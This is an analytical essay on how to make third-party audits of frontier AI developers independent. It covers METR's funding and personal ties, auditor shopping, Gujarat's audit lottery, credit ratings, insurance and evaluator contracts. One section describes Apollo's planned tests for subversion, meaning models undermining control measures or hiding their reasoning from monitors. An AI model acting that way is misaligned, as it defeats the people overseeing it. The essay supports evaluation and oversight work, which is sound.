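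Free credits tie METR to the developers. Gyges points out that model credits are what the developers sell, so an evaluator that refuses cash but takes credits still receives something worth millions. METR says openly that it uses "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation is small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026. But Enron's fees were an equally small share of Andersen's income, so a small percentage is only weak evidence of independence. METR can now afford to buy the credits for its own research. Doing so, and accepting free credits only for testing the supplier's models, would mostly solve the problem.

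The argument over shared funders mixes facts with guesses. Gyges traces $10 million of what METR raised in a recent six-month period to a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood where the money would end up, but admits "I can't prove" it. Bass (2026), in a hostile post on X, says that the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, one of those backers, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, and concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Even if the figure is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a gift from a shareholder is not a payment from the company. The $10 million is also only about a seventh of what METR raised in that period, so METR could probably survive without it.

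METR's own list of supporters contains a more direct link. It includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it. This doesn't show that anyone has influenced a finding. Anyone choosing a regulator should ask how much each funder gave and whether Tallinn and Schmidt still hold their Anthropic shares. The list includes neither detail, and it doesn't name RAND or Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Support us* discloses more, giving dated amounts for its donors, including Coefficient.

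These shares would make a funder want good news about Anthropic, but not about OpenAI. This matters for the Hugging Face investigation because the third investigator came from Redwood Research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies listing their shares. If that tie affected an investigation of OpenAI at all, it might well have made the investigation harsher. The pressure that the investigators themselves described, the fear of losing future access, would have made it more lenient.

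METR also has to compete for talent with the developers it assesses, as Barnes explains, so a developer might hire nearly anyone on its technical staff. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Under the accountants' rules, this person could not help assess any period when they worked at Anthropic. The conflict is clearer for the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. Under the US accountants' code of conduct, that person would have had to tell METR and stop assessing Anthropic until the talks ended. METR should have the same rule.

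The best-documented family tie is to OpenAI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Curi. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. This is a good answer by the SEC's standard, which applies to posts that relatives hold during the audit and the period it covers. But board appointments usually follow some weeks of discussion, so anyone choosing a regulator should also ask when the talks began and whether METR knew of them. From now on, the investigator should not work on OpenAI or manage people who do.

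Gyges thinks the social ties are closer than the friendships METR has disclosed, and notes that accountants would normally count having lived with or dated a client's staff as a conflict. Only individual signed answers could show whether anyone on a particular assessment has a closer tie. Gyges also mentions Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work. No accounting rule would disqualify METR over an acknowledgement from years ago, but it is a reason to keep Karnofsky out of decisions about METR's access.

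The most damaging evidence about dependence on companies for access comes from METR. In the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR says that its need for good relations with companies affected this design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions it resisted. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Dropping weak claims is normal, but METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, and readers can't tell whether it did. METR stands by its conclusions. It could make them easier to trust by logging every claim it drops for fear of offending a company and showing the log to an outside reviewer.

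Part of Gyges's complaint is about Anthropic's chief executive, who compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. METR used to reject such comparisons. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, or having claimed to provide meaningful oversight. It has since taken on much deeper work, so it can no longer answer its critics with that disclaimer. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which it could do quickly.

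By the table's criteria, METR passes on fees and could fix the problems with its credits and its list of funders within months. A few of its people should be recused from work on particular companies. METR would still depend on developers for access, and it cannot change that alone. The public evidence therefore supports using METR as an evaluator with named recusals, but not relying on it alone to say that a developer is safe.

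### Effective altruism and shared beliefs

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members decided that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and its donors paid for much of the early research on preventing one. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to the movement. The SEC has no rule about an auditor's beliefs, so an accountant who thinks fraud is widespread may still audit a bank.

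The critics disagree about how the shared outlook would bias METR. Bass says the same pool of money funds both frightening stories about AI and the evaluators who stand to gain from the fear, which would make METR exaggerate the dangers of AI. Gyges expects METR to go easy on its friends. Both could be right about different findings, and a reader can look for exaggeration and leniency in METR's record.

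METR's findings count against the cruder versions of both charges, that it exaggerates the risk and that it protects Anthropic. It has often agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which would be odd if it were simply exaggerating. *Why donate?* also lists a METR randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that someone trying to spread alarm would be unlikely to choose. And METR would not have written that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's warning threshold if it were simply protecting the company.

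This test could miss a milder bias, which would show up mainly where the evidence is ambiguous. In its November assessment, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Someone who already expects AI to automate research may find 80 percent natural, while a sceptic looking at the same interviews might say 40, without either being dishonest. Since Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, outsiders can't easily tell who is closer.

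An evaluator's beliefs also affect what it looks for. METR's mission centres on the risk of losing control of AI, so it will probably not spend as much time on fraud, privacy or discrimination. If a government made METR its only AI regulator, METR would probably neglect those harms, even if every report it wrote were fair. This seems a better argument against relying on a single evaluator from this community than any claim about its honesty.

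The evaluators' defenders reply that the field is small and expertise is scarce, which explains why so many of the ties exist but does not show that they are harmless. Few accountants in Houston understood energy trading, but that did not make Andersen's audit of Enron more reliable. Scarcity does justify a narrower remedy than excluding evaluators with ties. Replacing METR with a consultancy that sells a developer's products, as Accenture does, would swap a possible bias of outlook for a definite commercial interest.

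Recusal can't correct for a belief that the whole team shares, so the chooser has to bring in someone who doesn't share it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone relies on opaque judgement, and that developers should make the evidence about risk transparent. Where secrecy prevents that, a second reviewer with a different outlook could see the same confidential material. Both reviewers would first write down what they expect to find and which results would change their minds. If one later put AI's share of the acceleration at 80 percent and the other at 40, the report should include both numbers and identify the piece of evidence they disagree about.

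## Who pays the auditor and who picks it

A second reviewer is of little use if the developer can decide which of the two reports anyone sees. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20 percent chance of passing an audit, because even good auditors miss things. If the developer can quietly hire up to five auditors, one after another, and stop at the first pass, its chance of getting a pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67 percent

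This practice, called auditor shopping, works even if all five auditors are honest. The developer simply discards the reports that found the problem.

Shopping also makes a pass less informative. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and safe systems always pass. If the developer could hire only one auditor, a system that passed would have a 17 percent chance of being unsafe. If it could try five, the chance would be 40 percent, and a reader who saw only the final report couldn't tell how many it had tried. An AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a developer with an unsafe system would spend an average of about $1 million to $2 million on up to five audits, a trivial amount for a frontier company.

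These figures assume that auditors make independent mistakes. If all five run the same tests, they will mostly miss the same weakness, and the developer will gain less by trying another auditor. Shopping around is also limited today because few organisations can judge the filters in the running example. But most reformers want many more auditors, which would give developers more choice. A developer may not need to pay for several audits, because it can ask around and hire the auditor with a reputation for being the most lenient.

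The auditor's own finances also give it a reason to keep quiet. An auditor with six equal clients loses a sixth of its income, about 17 percent, if it offends one and that client leaves. If each of the other five then has a one in ten chance of leaving too, the expected loss rises to 25 percent. If it keeps quiet, it loses nothing unless somebody finds out. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the accord, in equal shares, would always get more of its income from each client than the 10 or 15 percent at which other professions start to worry. To get below 15 percent, it would need a seventh client of the same size.

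Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as cases in which dependence on a few large clients distorted auditors' incentives. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after years of clean audits, when €1.9 billion of its cash turned out not to exist. Their account of Boeing shows the pressure inspectors can face when the company they inspect pays them. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the government certified 96 percent of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39 percent of these employees reported "undue pressure" from managers, and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

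### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its dirtier factories have had to submit a pollution audit every year, and at first each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since an auditor could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing a false report.

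In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the regulator considered the audits useless and barely reviewed them. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

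The researchers worked with the regulator to test a new system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor assigned by lottery. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the result. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

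Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7 percent of plants were over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the rechecks found that 59 percent were. The auditors had placed most readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table compares the two systems.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
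| --- | --- | --- |
| Average fee per audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and under the new system they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit, so better auditors can't explain the change.

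The plants also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 percent reduction. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

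The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was just above the limit. Honest audits changed what factories did only where they expected someone to act on the results. The accord attaches no legal penalty to a bad audit, so better auditors alone might change little.

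Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. They have suggestive evidence about paying auditors for accuracy, because auditors' readings jumped just as it began. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another. A flat fee does little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and choosing the auditor by lottery does little if the plant can bribe the winner and nobody rechecks the work. The more readings an auditor falsifies, the more likely it is that one will be rechecked. If each false reading has a 20 percent chance of a recheck, an auditor who invents five has a 67 percent chance of having at least one rechecked.

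Gujarat's pollution board approved a version of the reforms in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. J-PAL adds that plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and software now assigns the auditors at random. This is encouraging for AI, because it may be easier to stop developers choosing their auditors than to find somebody else to pay.

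An AI audit is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, which a second competent laboratory should be able to reproduce closely. Two competent evaluators may attack a model in different ways and reach different answers. A recheck could still show whether an auditor ran the tests it described and counted the failures correctly. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries and could fade if recheckers began to collude with auditors. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a frontier developer would.

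### What credit ratings add

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, provide a long record of what happens when the payer changes. Investors originally paid for the ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for about four years both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the borrowers.

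*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average issuer saved about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

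Higher ratings can still be accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same two switches and found that agencies paid by borrowers became relatively better at predicting defaults. Companies they rated more optimistically also went on to earn larger profits. Bonsall attributes this to borrowers sharing more private information with an agency they have hired. Both studies could be right, since S&P may have learned more about its clients and also become more lenient with them. But an AI auditor may not need a fee to get the information, because METR obtained unusually deep access at Anthropic without one.

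Other research examines the effect of more competition between rating agencies. Moody's and S&P long dominated the market, but a smaller agency, Fitch, grew quickly from the late 1990s. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than a tenth of ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth between industries to study the effect of competition. Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less well. Where Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was large.

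Ordinary ratings shopping doesn't explain this well, because Moody's and S&P still rated nearly every bond that Fitch did. One possible explanation is that an agency protects its reputation to earn future profits, so it has less reason to be careful once a competitor has reduced those profits. The temptation to be lenient is stronger because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, and dangerous failures of frontier models are rarer still.

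A later paper, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), disputes the finding. It allowed for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained ground, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. It also found that stricter regulation weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

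This evidence is too mixed to show that competition always lowers standards, but it gives little reason to expect competition alone to raise them. Fathom, a nonprofit, drafted model legislation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), yet its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than the compulsory ones Fathom wants for catastrophic risks.

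Making investors pay again wouldn't remove the conflict of interest either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that agencies paid by investors lean towards ratings that suit their clients' positions. An investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high. A bank that had built its customer service on a developer's model might likewise want that model to get a good safety report.

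### How Underwriters Laboratories earned trust

Manufacturers pay for the tests behind the UL mark, yet Americans have relied on it for more than a century. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring for fire insurers at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 and opened a small testing laboratory with insurers' money the following year. The laboratory, the predecessor of UL Solutions, took the name Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901 and published its first safety standard, for fire doors, in 1903. Manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' support.

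UL had several advantages over Gujarat's auditors. Its first backers paid for the damage when an approved product started a fire, so they wanted accurate tests. Fires were also common enough to expose a bad approval fairly quickly. UL tested products for thousands of manufacturers, so it could afford to lose almost any one of them. For much of the twentieth century, a manufacturer that failed UL's test had few other places to go, and many local electrical inspectors wouldn't accept equipment without an approved mark. Other laboratories now compete with UL, but they mostly test against the same published standards, and a federal agency decides which of them may approve equipment for workplaces.

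A dishonest client could still mislead UL. Federal Pacific Electric made circuit breakers for millions of American homes. In 1980 its new owner disclosed that the company had deceived UL to get many of its products approved.

UL's model could work well for products built on AI, such as customer-service agents, because an auditor would have thousands of potential clients, failures are frequent, and large customers can insist on a certificate. It would work badly for the models in the running example, because an auditor would have only a handful of clients and might wait years to learn that it had approved bad filters. Governments could create some of the missing conditions by buying only certified models and making every certifier use the same standard, but they can't safely create the frequent accidents that taught UL which of its tests were wrong.

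### Other ways to pay and pick

In an appendix on alternatives to paying auditors directly, Brundage and colleagues list industry levies, funds run by regulators, payment by insurers, payment by large customers, and mixtures of these. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but find the evidence too thin to recommend any one model. The table also includes current practice, direct government funding, philanthropy and Gujarat's lottery.

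| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks | What could still bias the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present practice | The developer, or donors | The developer | Fear of losing the client or the access |
| Pooled levy | All developers, or their suppliers | The body that runs the pool | Developers' influence over that body |
| Government funding | Taxpayers | A public agency | Politicians who want to help or punish a developer |
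| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | Donors' investments and the need for access |
| Random assignment | Any of the other payers | A lottery among qualified auditors | Secret payments after the draw |
| Large customers | Banks, hospitals and other buyers | The buyers | Buyers' dependence on the model |
| Insurers | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | Competition for premiums, and losses beyond its capital |

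A pooled levy is the most promising source of money. Each developer pays the same whether its audit goes well or badly, so an auditor of six developers can offend one without losing a sixth of its income. The rate could be low. If the industry's revenue were $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million. AAL-3 audits of six developers at $5 million each would cost $30 million a year, leaving $70 million for rechecks and training. Payment would have to be compulsory, as with a FINRA for AI. An industry body could favour auditors that its members liked, so a public agency or an independent board should choose the auditors.

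Governments can already pay for serious testing. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million a year. Public money means the auditor doesn't depend on the company it audits for income, but a minister who dislikes a finding can cut next year's budget. Public funding also makes political favouritism easier if the same officials choose the auditor. A fixed levy that the agency keeps automatically would be safer than an annual grant.

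Philanthropy got most of today's nonprofit evaluators started and can support work that no client would buy. Its weakness is that donors can have stakes in developers. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations, allows donors to keep such stakes secret. Requiring disclosure would fix that. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may worry about future access, which neither disclosure nor a change of payer would prevent.

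Large customers have a good reason to find faults before they buy. But each would rather someone else paid for the audit, and few would pay to check a model that the developer uses only internally.

A lottery can work even when there are few auditors. Suppose three organisations are qualified to judge the filters. Two would pass an unsafe system 10 percent of the time, and the third would pass it 50 percent of the time. A developer that knew this would choose the third. A lottery would cut the chance of a wrong pass to about 23 percent, and rechecks might eventually identify the lenient auditor and remove it from the list. If only one organisation is qualified, a public body should appoint it and pay a second team to repeat part of the work.

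The best combination on this evidence is a compulsory levy, a public list of qualified auditors for each kind of risk, and a lottery that assigns each developer an auditor for two or three years. The developer could object to the assigned auditor only by showing a conflict of interest. A second auditor from the list would recheck a random part of the work, and the levy fund would pay more for accurate audits. This copies the Gujarat reforms fairly closely, though nobody has tried it on AI.

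None of this exists yet, and Stanciuc reports that Anthropic gives that as its reason for paying Accenture itself. A developer that has to hire its own auditor under the accord can still make it harder to shop for a favorable one. The independent committee of its board could choose the auditor and sign the contract, rather than the managers whose work is being audited. The company could also name every auditor it approached in the past two years and say whether each one started or finished an audit. If four auditors had examined the system without reporting, readers would then know to be suspicious of a pass from the fifth.

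The developer could also pay the whole fee before the auditor starts. New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree in 2008 to charge in advance, as Duflo and colleagues note. Paying in advance protects the current fee, but the auditor may still want the next contract.

### The case for compulsory insurance

Several US laws and bills would let developers choose their own auditor. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July that would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. A new Connecticut law sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court. The essay's main objection is that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs under these schemes.

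It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. The law would hold a developer responsible for harm its models cause and require it to carry insurance against claims for that harm. The insurer would then risk its own money on its judgement of the developer. It could send in an auditor, lower the premium for good safeguards and refuse to cover a model it considered too dangerous. If the law made insurance a condition of release, that refusal would stop the release.

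Suppose a policy for the developer in the running example covers up to $1 billion of harm. With sound filters, the chance of a claim for the full amount is 0.1 percent a year, so the insurer expects to pay out $1 million a year. With broken filters, the chance is 1 percent and the expected payout is $10 million. Learning which is true could be worth up to $9 million a year to the insurer, so it has a good reason to spend $1 million on an AAL-2 audit. It also wants an auditor who finds problems, because a lenient one would cost it money.

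In comments to a California working group, the Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) argues that liability also grows with the risk without new legislation, and leaves developers, who often know the precautions best, to find the cheapest ones. Developers and their customers could divide much of the liability by contract, but not liability for harm to outsiders, who are not party to it.

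An insurer that covers several developers has a further reason to invest in safety. Another article for the Institute for Law and AI, whose author works for an AI insurance company, compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who installs fireproof materials also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it may pay for precautions that no single owner would buy. Similarly, an AI insurer might pay for better tests of filters and share them with all its clients.

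The developer would still choose its insurer, so it could shop around, and one insurer might mistake an unsafe system for a safe one and offer a cheap policy. But that insurer would have to pay if the system caused harm, which is a real improvement for accidents that happen often. The improvement is weaker for rare accidents, because the managers who sold the policy may collect bonuses for years before a claim arrives. Sceptics of regulation by insurance point out that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

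Insurers also lack the knowledge the scheme assumes they have. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models a client runs, how it governs them, or whether its claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could not reliably verify clients' claims about their security. An insurer would therefore have to hire the same scarce evaluators as everyone else.

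Some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Others see a market in smaller claims. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a policy from HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, that covers small and medium businesses for harms such as water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation instructions. Such claims are frequent and limited in size, so they are much easier to price than an attack with a biological weapon.

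### Losses larger than any insurer's capital

Compulsory insurance works worst for the disasters that most worry people about frontier AI, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose the broken filters create a 0.1 percent chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that does $1 trillion of harm, and the insurer has $10 billion of capital. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year, but the expected loss to the insurer is at most $10 million. A safeguard that halved the risk for $50 million a year would save the public $500 million a year but the insurer at most $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

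Higher limits would help only up to a point. Property and casualty insurers in the United States together hold roughly $1 trillion of capital, and they need it for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they cover. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy more than $12 trillion by the end of 2024. A law that required cover for a loss of that size would in effect ban frontier AI, because no insurer could sell the policy. If the law required less cover, the insurer would have no financial reason to prevent losses above the required amount.

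The nuclear industry deals with part of this problem by sharing large losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each US reactor operator now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar scheme could make AI developers watch one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make each developer partly responsible for catastrophes that its competitors cause, which might lead them to insure one another and share safety technology. But the nuclear pool is spread over more than 90 reactors. To match it, six AI developers would each have to contribute about $2.7 billion, and the total would still cover less than 2 percent of the cost of the $1 trillion pandemic. Price-Anderson also limits what the operators owe, so the public bears the rest unless Congress makes the operators pay more.

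CSIS favours a federal backstop on the Price-Anderson model for losses that private insurers can't absorb. Trout (2024) would go further and have the government insure AI disasters directly. Developers of the largest models would have to join and pay a risk-based fee, so a developer with weak filters would pay more every year, before any disaster happened. This would give developers a better incentive than a cheap public guarantee, which would encourage them to take risks at taxpayers' expense. But to set the fee, the government would need auditors who could tell strong filters from weak ones, and developers would have a new reason to influence those auditors.

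Trout accepts that even a government couldn't pay for a disaster that threatened human survival. No premium can give an insurer enough reason to prevent a loss that would leave nobody alive to make a claim. For that risk, and for the pandemic in the example, a public body needs the power to stop a release based on the evidence, and it needs auditors who are funded by the levy and not picked by the developer. Insurers are better suited to harms they can afford to cover, such as data leaks, faulty agents and most cyberattacks, because a bad audit would cost them money and they would soon find out that it was bad.

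## What the contract must guarantee: access, publication and dismissal

Even if a levy paid the auditor and a lottery chose it, the auditor could see and publish only what its contract with the developer allowed. Two of METR's reviews of the same Anthropic risk report show how much these terms matter. For the lightweight review of October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues could read only the report, and Anthropic could have stopped publication. For METR's review of a different section, published sixteen days later, Anthropic supplied extensive internal data and could redact the text but not block it. METR could challenge Anthropic's account of its speed-up because it had seen the private figures.

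METR had the same expertise, funders and friends at Anthropic on both dates. Someone who had vetted METR but hadn't read the agreements would have trusted the two reviews equally.

### Scope and who sets it

A developer that decides what an evaluator tests may be able to get a favourable result without influencing the findings. In the running example, it could ask an evaluator to test whether the filters block a list of known attacks, and leave out the unfiltered version that its own staff use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for doing that work. OpenAI still wrote the list itself, although publishing it lets critics see what is missing.

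The four organisations OpenAI appointed in November have different amounts of freedom. METR sets its own priorities and can search the records of the model's training run and try to provoke bad behaviour from saved versions, according to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

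Apollo is sending six people for four months, and they have the most precisely defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for subversion, meaning a model undermining the methods that keep it or its successors under control. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

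Claims like these are better than a general request to "assess alignment" because evidence could prove each of them wrong. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use, though no number of clean transcripts could fully establish it. That claim depends on the one about reasoning, because if models can hide their reasoning, finding no attempts is only weak evidence that there were none. Apollo plans to cover both claims in one report and training in another. Each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

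An evaluator also needs some way to follow evidence outside the agreed question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a limited version, in which Transluce can ask for more access as it works and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Every contract should include these terms because they barely burden an honest developer and they make suspicious refusals public.

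### Access and Altman's promise

According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the six METR staff who now have employee-like access. EconoTimes notes, however, that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings. The staff also lack access to some information, such as the models' architecture.

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" there too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published later that month, explains why this would help. Evaluators used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do serious harm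 inside the company long before release, and the danger then depends partly on the company's monitors and procedures, which an outsider with only the model can't inspect.

OpenAI's November agreements give less access than Altman promised. For the first stage of its work, Apollo will get selected models and training checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), relevant training data, test results, and monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. It can also talk to researchers who can explain this material. Transluce will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited reasoning. It will also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to employee-level access.

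Critics soon said that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx also objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. In the running example, those messages might be the only record of an engineer's warning that the filters were not ready.

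OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

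The critics are right that the present agreements fall short of the access an employee would have, since they cover only selected models and approved staff. Mowshowitz largely agrees, but accepts that the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, which requires much less. OpenAI could still keep its promise next year, and starting with narrow access is a reasonable way to find security problems. But readers should judge the coming reports by the access OpenAI gave, not the access Altman described.

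### Time and computing

Apollo Research now has much more time at OpenAI than it had for its pre-release assessment of GPT-6 Astra, when it worked with a nearly final version for three days and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. If all six members of the new team work full time for four months, they will put in about 104 person-weeks, or 26 for each claim. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on its single question at Anthropic, so Apollo's plan looks realistic.

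If Apollo's pilot began when Apollo announced it on 16 November, it will end in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI could release several models before then. A contract can deal with this by requiring an interim report before any major release, or by requiring the developer to say so publicly if it releases a model before the evaluators have finished.

OpenAI will pay Transluce no fee but will cover its computing costs and supply the devices Transluce's staff use on site. Supplying the devices is sensible for security, but the owner of a computer can usually see what people search for on it. A safety team that knew which transcripts worried the evaluators could prepare its explanations in advance. The contract should therefore let only a security team separate from the people under assessment read the search logs.

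### Publication and redaction

Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments, half of the models have a serious weakness, and the evaluators find 60 percent of those weaknesses. Thirty assessments will end in an unfavourable report. If developers veto all thirty, the public will see only the seventy favourable reports. The harm is that nobody outside the developers and evaluators will learn which thirty models failed. About 29 percent of the models with favourable reports would have a serious weakness with or without the veto, provided that evaluators don't soften their findings to get them published.

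A reader who knew that all 100 assessments had started could identify the missing reports. An evaluator that must accept a veto should therefore insist on announcing the work before it begins. Apollo and Transluce announced their pilots in advance, so people will notice if a report never appears.

Redaction is harder to judge, because much of what a developer removes is really secret. In its November reports, METR could disclose which redactions mattered, but it found some of them hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. In an earlier review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. This helps readers, who otherwise have to take the developer's word that a redaction was necessary.

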